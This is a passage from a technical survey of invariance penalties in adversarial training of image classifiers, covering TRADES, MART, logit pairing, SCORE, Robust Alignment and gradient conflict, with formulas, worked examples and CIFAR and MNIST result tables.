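Training needs a smooth loss in place of these counts. With two classes, a network can output a single score f(x) whose sign gives the label. The product f(x)f(x′) is positive when both images get the same label, and zero or negative when the attacker has moved the score to or past the boundary. TRADES (Zhang et al.) puts this product into a loss function φ that is at least 1 when its argument is zero or negative, such as the hinge loss, max(1 − t, 0). For any positive λ, the average of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ), with the worst x′ for each image, is then at least as large as the share of images whose label the attacker can change.

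They proved that this average, plus a term for the ordinary classification loss, limits how far robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error. They also proved that the limit is tight in the worst case, since some data distributions come arbitrarily close to it. Both results cover only two classes. For more classes, Zhang and colleagues substituted a multi-class loss and called this step heuristic, so the proven limit doesn't apply directly to networks for CIFAR-10. An upper limit on robust error also doesn't guarantee that clean accuracy will stay high.

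### The TRADES loss

In its usual form, the TRADES loss is

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \text{CE}(p(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, p(x) is the list of output probabilities for x, and β, which equals 1/λ, sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another:

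$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero if the two lists are equal and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, so swapping p and q usually changes the value.

Classical adversarial training applies the label to the perturbed image, while TRADES applies it only to the clean image x. TRADES also uses a different attack, which searches for the perturbation that changes the model's output most, whether or not the change makes the correct class less likely. The search can't start exactly at x, because the divergence between the outputs for the clean and perturbed images is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient is also zero. TRADES therefore starts from x plus a tiny amount of random noise.

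For a worked example, let the clean probabilities be p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and those of the perturbed copy q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Then

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.392 - 0.183 + 0 = 0.208$$

with the last digit rounded. If the first class is correct, the clean cross-entropy is −ln 0.7, or about 0.357. The total loss is then about 0.57 at β = 1 and 1.61 at β = 6. A smaller shift, to q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), gives a penalty of only 0.027. Moving three times as much probability makes the penalty about eight times as large, so large changes dominate it.

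If the second class is correct instead, the network misclassifies the clean image, and the perturbation happens to correct the mistake. The penalty is still 0.208, because it doesn't depend on the label, and it still pulls the two outputs together. Only the cross-entropy term, now −ln 0.2 or about 1.61, pulls the clean output towards the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues varied β for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a 20-step PGD attack. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

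| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

As β rises, the network loses more clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it gains. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about four. Raising it from 3 to 5 adds one point of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by two. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same range of β raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the digits are easier to classify.

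Changing β only trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also compared TRADES with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. A WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES at β = 1 had both higher clean accuracy (88.64%) and higher robust accuracy (49.14%). At β = 6, clean accuracy fell to 84.92% and robust accuracy rose to 56.61%.

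### Virtual adversarial training

Penalties of this kind predate TRADES, and the early ones had a different purpose. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) used unlabelled images to improve ordinary accuracy. Their method looks for the small perturbation that changes the network's output most, then penalises that change. They called it virtual because it uses the network's current output in place of the missing label.

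The fuller version, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) described in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, measures the change with the KL divergence and treats the clean output as a constant. It limits the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of its largest entry. The gradient is again zero at the clean image, so the method takes it a tiny random step away, which approximates the direction in which the output changes fastest. One such gradient was enough in practice, so training takes at most about three times as much computation as usual.

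With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the penalty lowered the error on clean test images from 6.67% to 5.81%, while a version with random perturbations lowered it to 6.30%. With only 4,000 labels and a smaller network, the error was 14.87% with the penalty and 18.56% with random perturbations. An invariance penalty can therefore raise clean accuracy. But these networks did not have to withstand PGD at the usual perturbation budget, so the results don't show that the penalty can provide robustness without reducing accuracy.

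### Logit pairing and its defeat

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used an invariance penalty to improve robustness on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used hybrid adversarial training and added the squared difference between the clean and adversarial logits to the loss. They argued that a label indicates that x and x′ belong to the same class, but not that x′ is more similar to x than to any other image of that class. The penalty supplies this information, which they hoped would lead to better representations.

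At a budget of 16/255, reported accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% with mixed clean and adversarial training to 27.9% with logit pairing. The attacks took at most ten steps and were targeted, meaning that the attacker tried to make the model predict one particular wrong class.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced the accuracy to 0.6% at the same budget, using the same kind of attack with more steps. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the defence's own test code lowered accuracy considerably, and their final attack ran for up to 1,000 steps. It made the model predict the wrong class the attacker had chosen for 98.6% of images. The loss surface had become bumpier around some test images, so gradient search took longer but still succeeded.

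Engstrom and colleagues tested the publicly released model. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. The 0.6% therefore doesn't directly refute the 27.9%, though no one outside the original team could check the higher figure.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own models and tested several versions of the idea separately. One of them, logit squeezing, penalises large logits without comparing images. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent, at a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual size. The standard attack is ten-step PGD. The strong attack takes 400 steps from each of 100 random starting points.

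| Training | Clean accuracy | Standard attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 81.7 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Half clean, half adversarial images | 73.8 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| The same with logit pairing | 70.4 | 21.8 | 10.5 |
| Adversarial images only | 65.7 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| The same with logit pairing | 65.7 | 19.0 | 6.4 |

Logit squeezing scores best under the standard attack but has almost no robustness under the strong one. Adding logit pairing to mixed training raises accuracy under the strong attack by 3.2 points but lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points. When all the training images are adversarial, the gain disappears. Mosbach and colleagues tested only 1,000 images and were unsure whether the remaining gains were real robustness or further masking.

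The poor result for logit squeezing also casts doubt on logit pairing, because pairing partly works by limiting the size of the logits too. If a network halves all its logits, the squared difference between any two sets of them falls to a quarter, while every predicted label stays the same. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) makes this argument. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming less confident about every image, which brings it closer to the constant classifier. The KL penalty also shrinks when logits do, so TRADES has the same weakness in principle.

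### MART: more weight on misclassified images

TRADES applies the same penalty weight to every image. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) found that images the network gets wrong even without an attack matter more for robustness. They trained an eight-layer network adversarially on CIFAR-10, and it misclassified 13% of the clean training images. When they retrained it without perturbing those images, robust accuracy dropped sharply. Leaving the same number of correctly classified images unperturbed made little difference. A KL penalty on the misclassified images alone also raised robust accuracy more than the same penalty on an equal number of correctly classified ones.

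Their method, MART, therefore gives the penalty a weight that depends on the image:

$$L_{\text{MART}} = \text{BCE}(p(x'), y) + \beta\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

Here p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class for the clean image. BCE (boosted cross-entropy) is cross-entropy plus a term that grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. The perturbed image x′ comes from an ordinary PGD attack on the label.

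In the worked example, the KL divergence was 0.208. If the first class is correct, its clean probability is 0.7, so the weight is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.06. If the second class is correct, its clean probability is 0.2, so the weight is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.17. The network can also lower the penalty by raising p_y(x), so the weight acts as a mild classification loss on the clean image, which MART otherwise lacks.

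MART, by Wang and colleagues, starts from an objective that counts errors and is almost the same as the label-free upper bound behind TRADES. Both count a misclassified image twice if an attack can move it to another wrong class. The methods differ mainly in the smooth losses that replace these error counts, where TRADES applies the label to the clean image and MART applies it to the perturbed one.

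The KL term remains in use. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* later revised the term by changing how gradients flow through it and adding information about each class as a whole, to reduce the influence of unusual images. Training with the revised term set a record on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models.

### Comparing representations

Waseda and colleagues moved the comparison from the network's output to its representations. They started with a simple symmetric loss:

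$$L_{\text{sym}} = a\,\text{CE}(p(x'), y) + b\,\text{CE}(p(x), y) + \gamma\,\text{Dist}(z, z')$$

The first two terms are the hybrid adversarial training loss. The third is the distance between the clean and adversarial representations, weighted by γ. The loss is symmetric because the penalty can move either representation towards the other.

They defined the distance between z and z′ as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two. The representations (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96, so their distance is 0.04. The cosine doesn't depend on length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a distance of zero. A network therefore can't reduce this penalty just by shrinking its activations, as it could with logit pairing. It could still make the representations of all images point the same way, and the classification losses have to prevent that.

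Waseda and colleagues expected a penalty to work better on representations than on logits because earlier layers carry more varied information. The symmetric loss made the representations almost invariant. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between clean and adversarial representations was 0.9985, compared with 0.9693 for TRADES and 0.9423 for classical adversarial training. But in a two-dimensional plot of the clean representations, the classes were less clearly separated than under the team's improved method.

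More invariance doesn't necessarily mean more robustness. MART's cosine similarity was 0.9390, slightly below that of adversarial training, but its robust accuracy was more than five points higher. Robustness depends on whether the remaining change moves an image across a decision boundary, which the average angle doesn't measure.

### What the penalty could add to the labels

When the network is fully confident and correct on a clean image, the KL penalty equals the cross-entropy that adversarial training applies to the perturbed image. The clean probabilities are then 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so the divergence reduces to −ln p_y(x′). The two losses differ only when the clean output is uncertain or wrong.

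On an ambiguous image, adversarial training pushes the network to give the correct class a probability of 1 on the perturbed copy. The invariance penalty pulls that probability only towards the network's output on the clean image, which might be 0.6. This resembles the label smoothing of Lee and colleagues, except that the network's own uncertainty softens the target and nobody has to rank the images by difficulty. With less pressure to fit hard images under attack, the network might memorise fewer of them and keep more of the patterns that help on clean images. The penalty can also use unlabelled images, as in the robust self-training of Raghunathan and colleagues.

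However, the invariance penalty can't help in the artificial task constructed by Tsipras and colleagues, because an attacker can reverse the features that raise clean accuracy.

Waseda and colleagues compared the methods at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | TRADES | MART | Symmetric loss |
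|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.77 / 42.42 | 81.25 / 48.54 | 82.15 / 47.83 | 82.93 / 46.50 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.06 / 46.26 | 84.33 / 51.75 | 86.10 / 49.11 | 86.25 / 41.17 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.82 / 19.50 | 54.74 / 23.60 | 54.54 / 26.04 | 60.23 / 19.66 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 59.83 / 23.94 | 57.61 / 26.88 | 57.75 / 24.89 | 61.70 / 20.72 |

TRADES has 3 to 6 points more robust accuracy than adversarial training in every row, and 1 to 2.5 points less clean accuracy. This is a favourable trade-off, but it recovers none of the clean accuracy that adversarial training lost. In one row, MART matches adversarial training on clean accuracy and has almost three points more robust accuracy. The symmetric loss is inconsistent. It adds more than four points of clean accuracy for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, but lowers the larger network's robust accuracy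 on CIFAR-10 by five points. Part of the gain on CIFAR-100 may come from its clean classification loss rather than the distance term.

The adversarial training baseline is also weak. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports that, in benchmarks, just stopping classical adversarial training early matched the gains of almost all the methods proposed up to then, including TRADES.

### When TRADES overstates its robustness

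Logit pairing fell out of favour because it could mask gradients, but TRADES, which uses a similar penalty, became a standard baseline. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that TRADES can also mask gradients. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 several times with β = 3, changing only the random seed. The table gives percentages for a regular run and one they called unstable.

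| Run | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The unstable run has only half the regular run's robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It seems to reduce the trade-off when robustness is measured with PGD, because its clean accuracy and PGD accuracy are both higher than the regular run's. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers the unstable run's accuracy far more than PGD does, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

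Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if accuracy under PGD was at least eight percentage points higher than under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100 with batches of 256 images, all ten runs were unstable at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3 and none at β = 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. It was much rarer on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run in six at β = 1 and none at higher values. Lowering the learning rate during training, as most people do, removed the instability on CIFAR-100 at β = 3, but all three runs at β = 1 were still unstable, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

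The likely cause is that the penalty compares one output of the network with another. Training can lower the penalty by making the outputs stable, or by distorting the loss surface until the attack no longer finds the perturbations that change the outputs. In the unstable runs, the KL term's gradient spiked while the classification term's stayed fairly steady. At times the network classified the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones, so the attack used in training had stopped working.

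Some runs recovered by themselves after a single large weight update, so Li and colleagues devised a way to force one. After each pass through the training data, they used the gradient at the point where PGD had stopped to estimate how much further the loss could rise. If the estimate was too high, they added random noise to the images in the next ten batches. Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% in the unstable runs to 20.0% with this method, about the same as in regular runs.

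Masking is thus most common at low β, where TRADES has its highest clean accuracy. Measuring robustness only with PGD may therefore overstate it at the low-β end of a trade-off curve. Zhang and colleagues measured robustness this way for β between 0.1 and 5, though on CIFAR-10, where masking is rarer.

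## Whether a classifier should be invariant to every small perturbation

An invariance penalty assumes that every change within the perturbation budget is noise that doesn't alter what an image shows, so the network should respond to the altered image exactly as it does to the original. This reasoning combines the claim that the correct label stays the same throughout the budget with the much stronger claim that the network's probabilities and representations should stay the same too.

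### Small changes that alter the label

An ordinary adversarial example changes a network's prediction but not the label people would give the input. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) investigates the opposite failure, in which people would change their label but the network's prediction stays the same.

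The researchers used MNIST digits. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, their program took training images of 3s, rotated, shifted and resized them slightly, and picked the version closest to the 8. It then moved each pixel of the 8 towards the matching pixel of the 3, by at most a set budget of 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program altered 100 digits at each budget, and one of the researchers altered others by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on the same new label.

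The table gives the success rates in percent. The last two columns show how often a network's prediction matched the new label, counting only digits that people relabelled.

| Budget | Success, automatic | Success, by hand | Agreement, ordinary network | Agreement, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 26 | 33 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 88 | 51 | 16 |

The network adversarially trained with a budget of 0.3 agreed with people far less often than the ordinary one. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network mathematically guaranteed to have at least 87% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4. It gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the digits altered by hand. The guarantee is correct, but it treats the original label as the right answer even when people no longer see that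 digit.

A classifier can be robust to changes of up to 0.4 per pixel because they can raise a black pixel only from 0 to 0.4 and lower a white one only from 1 to 0.6. A network that only checks whether each pixel is above 0.5 still identifies the original digit, although people may read the greys as a different one.

Clean accuracy doesn't measure this failure. Yang and colleagues found that MNIST images from different classes are further apart than either budget, so the dataset contains none of these in-between digits. The adversarially trained network still labelled 99% of normal digits correctly. The experiment therefore shows that a network can be too invariant, but not that excessive invariance causes the loss of clean accuracy.

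Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding a measure of distance good enough to solve the problem is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Such a measure would always have to place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, so anyone who had it could classify every image by comparing it with one example per class.

### From digits to photographs

The usual CIFAR budget of 8/255 is about a tenth of the smaller digit budget. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10 and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another, but these changes are three to four times the usual budget.

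In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could still recognise images after perturbations of up to 8/255. They ran AutoAttack on a network with 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time, and collected the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images it got wrong under attack. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters, or one person with high confidence, gave the original label.

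By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the whole test set, were no longer valid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest no longer showed a clear object.

The figure of 7% is rough. All three labellers belonged to the research team, and they also mislabelled some of the clean versions, so some of the 727 images may have been unclear from the start. But AutoAttack is designed to fool the network, and an attack designed to fool people might change more labels. The assumption that the label stays fixed seems to hold for most CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 and to fail for a noticeable minority.

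The 727 invalid images explain little of the gap between the network's accuracy under attack and people's accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated people's accuracy at 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly label every image the network got right under attack. Excluding the invalid images raises that estimate to 96.46% and the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

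Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, suggested that images near the decision boundary can change class within the perturbation budget, and that forcing the network to keep the original label when they do produces a poor boundary. They gave each training image its own budget, which raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness only marginally. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) similarly suggests that adversarial training pushes the boundary further from some images than robustness requires, especially from those already close to it.

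### Probabilities that ought to change

Even when a perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, it may change the correct probabilities. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for a blurry photograph and 0.7 for a perturbed copy. "Cat" is the best answer for both, but a perfect classifier would be less certain about the copy.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the usual robust error wrongly penalises this classifier. Write q(x) for the true class probabilities of an image and p(x) for the network's. In terms of the KL divergence, the usual error is

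$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'} \text{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big]$$

where x′ ranges over all permitted perturbed copies of x. Their replacement, the self-consistent robust error or SCORE, differs in a single symbol:

$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'} \text{KL}\big(q(x')\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big]$$

In the example, the perfect classifier gives the copy a probability of 0.7. The usual error, measured against 0.9, is about 0.12, while SCORE, measured against the true 0.7, is zero. More generally, the classifier that outputs the true probabilities everywhere has the lowest possible SCORE, but usually not the lowest robust error. So with SCORE, accuracy and robustness no longer conflict as goals.

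The difficulty is that nobody knows the true probabilities for a perturbed photograph. Pang and colleagues get round this by replacing the KL divergence with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which leads to

$$|R_{\text{usual}} - C| \le R_{\text{SCORE}} \le R_{\text{usual}} + C$$

Here C is the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget, averaged over images. The right-hand side means that lowering the usual error also lowers an upper limit on SCORE. But if training pushes the usual error to zero, SCORE must be at least C, because the network's predictions have become smoother than the true probabilities. In a one-dimensional example where C was about 0.12, SCORE started to rise once the usual error had fallen to roughly that value.

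Training with an unsquared distance worked poorly, so Pang and colleagues used the squared error between the two lists of probabilities. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, replacing the KL divergence in TRADES with squared error raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.44%. In classical adversarial training, the same change raised robust accuracy by one percentage point and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points.

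These gains support the theory only indirectly. The squared-error loss still compares the output for a perturbed image with a target that doesn't depend on the perturbation, so it still favours invariance. It also produces smaller gradients than the KL divergence, whose logarithm makes gradients large for images whose correct class has a very low probability. The smaller gradients alone might explain the improvement.

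Pang and colleagues' redefinition also relies on the weaker half of the premise, that the most probable label stays the same within the perturbation budget. Without this assumption, a SCORE of zero does not guarantee perfect robust accuracy as researchers normally measure it. The assumption fails in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the attacker's shifts make the wrong class more probable. A classifier that follows the true probabilities has a SCORE of zero there, yet the attack fools it on almost every input. The new definition would remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness without making the classifier any less vulnerable.

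### Representations that move with the perturbation

Keeping the representation fixed is an even stricter requirement. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that adversarial training already makes networks too invariant. They found that an attack moved the logits of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 less on images where it succeeded than on images where it failed. They think the network has learnt to ignore information in the perturbation that could have helped it place the decision boundary.

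A simpler explanation is that an image close to the boundary needs only a small change in its logits to cross it, so successful attacks may be associated with small logit changes however the network was trained. Wang and Liu found the opposite pattern in an ordinary network, but they tested that network with random perturbations and the adversarially trained one with PGD, so the reversal may come from the difference in attacks.

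A related experiment by Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, changed the perturbations themselves. It used a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 at the usual budget:

1. Train the network adversarially, but leave images that it misclassifies unperturbed.
2. Call a correctly classified image a boundary sample if a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the budget, is enough to change its label.
3. Train again with boundary samples perturbed by only 0.8/255, or not at all.
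4. For comparison, weaken the perturbations of all the other correctly classified images instead.

Weaker perturbations on the boundary samples left robust accuracy almost unchanged, and setting them to 0.8/255 improved clean accuracy. Weaker perturbations on the other images severely reduced robustness. Wang and colleagues published these results as graphs, without exact figures.

They conclude that full-strength perturbations of boundary samples complicate the decision boundary without making the network more robust. This is plausible even without a theory of representations, because if a tenth of the budget already changes an image's label, the network is unlikely to withstand the full budget on that image, and there is little robust accuracy to lose. The conclusion also fits Lee and colleagues' finding that hard images help with clean accuracy but contribute little robustness. It is harder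 to reconcile with the experiment behind MART, in which leaving misclassified images unperturbed sharply lowered robust accuracy.

From this, Wang and colleagues derived a target that they call Robust Alignment. Let h(x) be the representation at any layer and Δ = x′ − x the adversarial perturbation. For every μ between 0 and 1, the target is

$$h(x+\mu\Delta) - h(x) = \mu\,\big(h(x') - h(x)\big)$$

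The representation may change as long as the label does not, but it should change in proportion to the perturbation. If the full perturbation moves an activation from 2 to 6, half the perturbation should move it to 4. This definition rules out sudden jumps but still allows complete invariance, since both sides of the equation are zero when the representation doesn't move.

Wang and colleagues regard the equation as a guiding idea and train with a different penalty. They make two random variants of each image, ẋ and ẍ, by cropping and flipping it, and attack both. They then blend the two attacked variants with a random weight λ and compare the network's output for the blend with the same blend of its clean outputs:

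$$\text{JS}\Big(p\big(\lambda\dot{x}' + (1-\lambda)\ddot{x}'\big),\; \lambda\,p(\dot{x}) + (1-\lambda)\,p(\ddot{x})\Big)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. If the clean variants have "cat" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and λ is 0.5, the output for the blend of attacked variants should be 0.7. At λ = 1, the formula reduces to an ordinary invariance penalty between ẋ and its attacked copy. For any other λ, the target also depends only on the clean variants, so the penalty trains the network to ignore the attack and is a form of invariance regularisation, despite the argument that led to it.

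The full method combines this penalty with the weaker perturbations for boundary samples. The table compares it with TRADES and with consistency training, an older method that penalises differences between the outputs for two attacked variants of an image. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent. All figures are averages of three runs from Wang and colleagues.

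| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | TRADES | Consistency training | Robust Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 79.67 / 47.62 | 83.42 / 47.72 | 83.69 / 47.94 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49 / 50.96 | 85.35 / 51.88 | 86.90 / 50.83 | 87.54 / 51.76 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 55.39 / 24.51 | 58.53 / 25.39 | 58.53 / 25.65 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95 / 27.27 | 59.51 / 27.71 | 60.84 / 27.74 | 59.89 / 27.81 |

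For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Robust Alignment beats adversarial training by 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.2 points of robust accuracy. It beats consistency training by only 0.3 and 0.2 points, about the size of the variation between runs. Its clean accuracy of 83.69% is still about ten points below that of an ordinary ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, the larger network's clean accuracy is almost a point lower with Robust Alignment than with consistency training.

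The earlier method of Wang and Liu is a better test of the idea, because its penalty requires only that the logits change at an even rate along the path from the clean image to the attacked one, without pushing them towards the clean output. It raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.20% and robust accuracy from 46.74% to 48.00% when added to adversarial training. With consistency training, it reached 84.12% and 48.98%, better on both measures than the 2026 method with the same network and dataset. But it lowered MART's clean accuracy by 2.5 points and left TRADES almost unchanged. The best result thus came from combining smooth change with an invariance penalty, which counts against the claim that invariance is the main problem.

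### What an adjustable penalty requires

Defenders of invariance penalties can reply that training need not enforce exact invariance. The penalty is added to the classification loss, so the network can still respond to a perturbation if this lowers the classification loss by more than it raises the penalty. Small changes in the network's output also add little to the penalty, as the worked example for TRADES showed.

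Pang and colleagues' own experiments support this reply. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a million additional generated images, using the squared-error version of TRADES. Lowering the penalty weight β from 6 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 89.28%, while robust accuracy fell only from 60.78% to 60.13%. Much of the penalty's strictness at β = 6 was evidently unnecessary for that network. They also call it reasonable to assume that the label stays fixed within the perturbation budget, and object only to assuming that the class probabilities do.

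But β is the same for every image. A value low enough to allow useful changes in the output for an ambiguous photograph also allows harmful changes for a clear one. The boundary-sample experiment suggests that the right penalty strength differs from image to image. MART varies the penalty, but it gives more weight to images on which the network is unsure, and the case for invariance is often weakest for those images.

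## The conflict between invariance and classification gradients

Even if invariance is a sensible goal, training for it may interfere with learning to classify. The same weight updates have to lower both the classification loss and the invariance penalty. Waseda and colleagues argue that these two losses often pull the weights in opposite directions, and that this gradient conflict is one of two reasons the penalty reduces accuracy. The other reason they give is that clean and adversarial images share batch normalisation.

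### When two losses pull apart

The gradient of a loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises when that weight increases. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. If two losses have gradients g₁ and g₂, a step of size η down the first loss changes the second by about

$$\Delta L_2 \approx -\eta\; g_1\cdot g_2$$

The inner product g₁·g₂ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is negative, the step raises the second loss, and the gradients conflict. Long gradients have large inner products, so researchers usually divide by the two lengths to get the cosine similarity:

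$$\cos\varphi = \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}$$

The cosine is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite gradients.

For example, a model might have two parameters, a and b, and the losses A = (a − 1)² + (b − 1)² and B = (a + 2)² + (b − 1)². At a = b = 0, the gradients are (−2, −2) and (4, −2). Their inner product is −8 + 4 = −4, and their cosine similarity is about −0.32. The table shows the effect of one step with η = 0.1.

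| Update | New (a, b) | Loss A | Loss B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 2.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| Down A | (0.2, 0.2) | 1.28 | 5.48 | 6.76 |
| Down B | (−0.4, 0.2) | 2.60 | 3.20 | 5.80 |
| Down A + B | (−0.2, 0.4) | 1.80 | 3.60 | 5.40 |
| Down A + B, after projection | (−0.18, 0.54) | 1.60 | 3.52 | 5.13 |

A gradient descent step on either the invariance loss or the classification loss alone raises the other. But networks usually train on the sum of the two, and a step on the sum lowers both losses here because both fall as b grows.

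Gradient conflict is a concept from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) defined it as a negative cosine between two tasks' gradients. They noted that conflict is not harmful by itself, since averaging the gradients still gives the correct direction for reducing the average loss. They expected harm only when two other conditions also hold. One gradient must be much larger than the other, so that it dominates the update. The loss surface must also curve sharply, so that the step lowers the dominant task's loss less, and raises the other task's loss more, than expected from the gradients.

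Their remedy, PCGrad, changes the gradients before the update. When two of them conflict, it removes from each the part that points against the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2$$

In the example, A's gradient becomes (−1.2, −2.4), which is at right angles to B's, and B's becomes (3, −3). Both losses are lower after the projected step than after an ordinary step down the sum (last row of the table). However, the projected step is 27% longer, and an ordinary step of that length would reduce the sum to 5.10, slightly lower than with projection.

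Yu and colleagues proved that one projected step beats an ordinary one if the loss surface curves sharply enough, the step is large enough and

$$\cos\varphi \le -\frac{2\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|^2+\|g_2\|^2}$$

The gradients have to be exactly opposite if they are equally long, but a cosine of about −0.2 is enough if one is ten times as long as the other. In experiments, PCGrad improved results on several sets of tasks, by more than 30 percentage points in some reinforcement learning problems.

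Later papers questioned whether PCGrad helps because it removes the conflict. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad works well only if it goes through the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient isn't always right. This objection matters less for adversarial training, because with only two losses the order makes no difference.

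Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) raise a more general doubt in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*. They added up the task losses and used standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques from single-task training. This matched or beat complex multi-task methods on popular supervised and reinforcement learning problems. They suggest that many of those methods work partly as regularisers, which would explain why they improve on a poorly regularised baseline. Their experiments don't cover adversarial training, but they are a reason to ask for evidence that removing a measured conflict caused the better result.

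### Two one-way penalties

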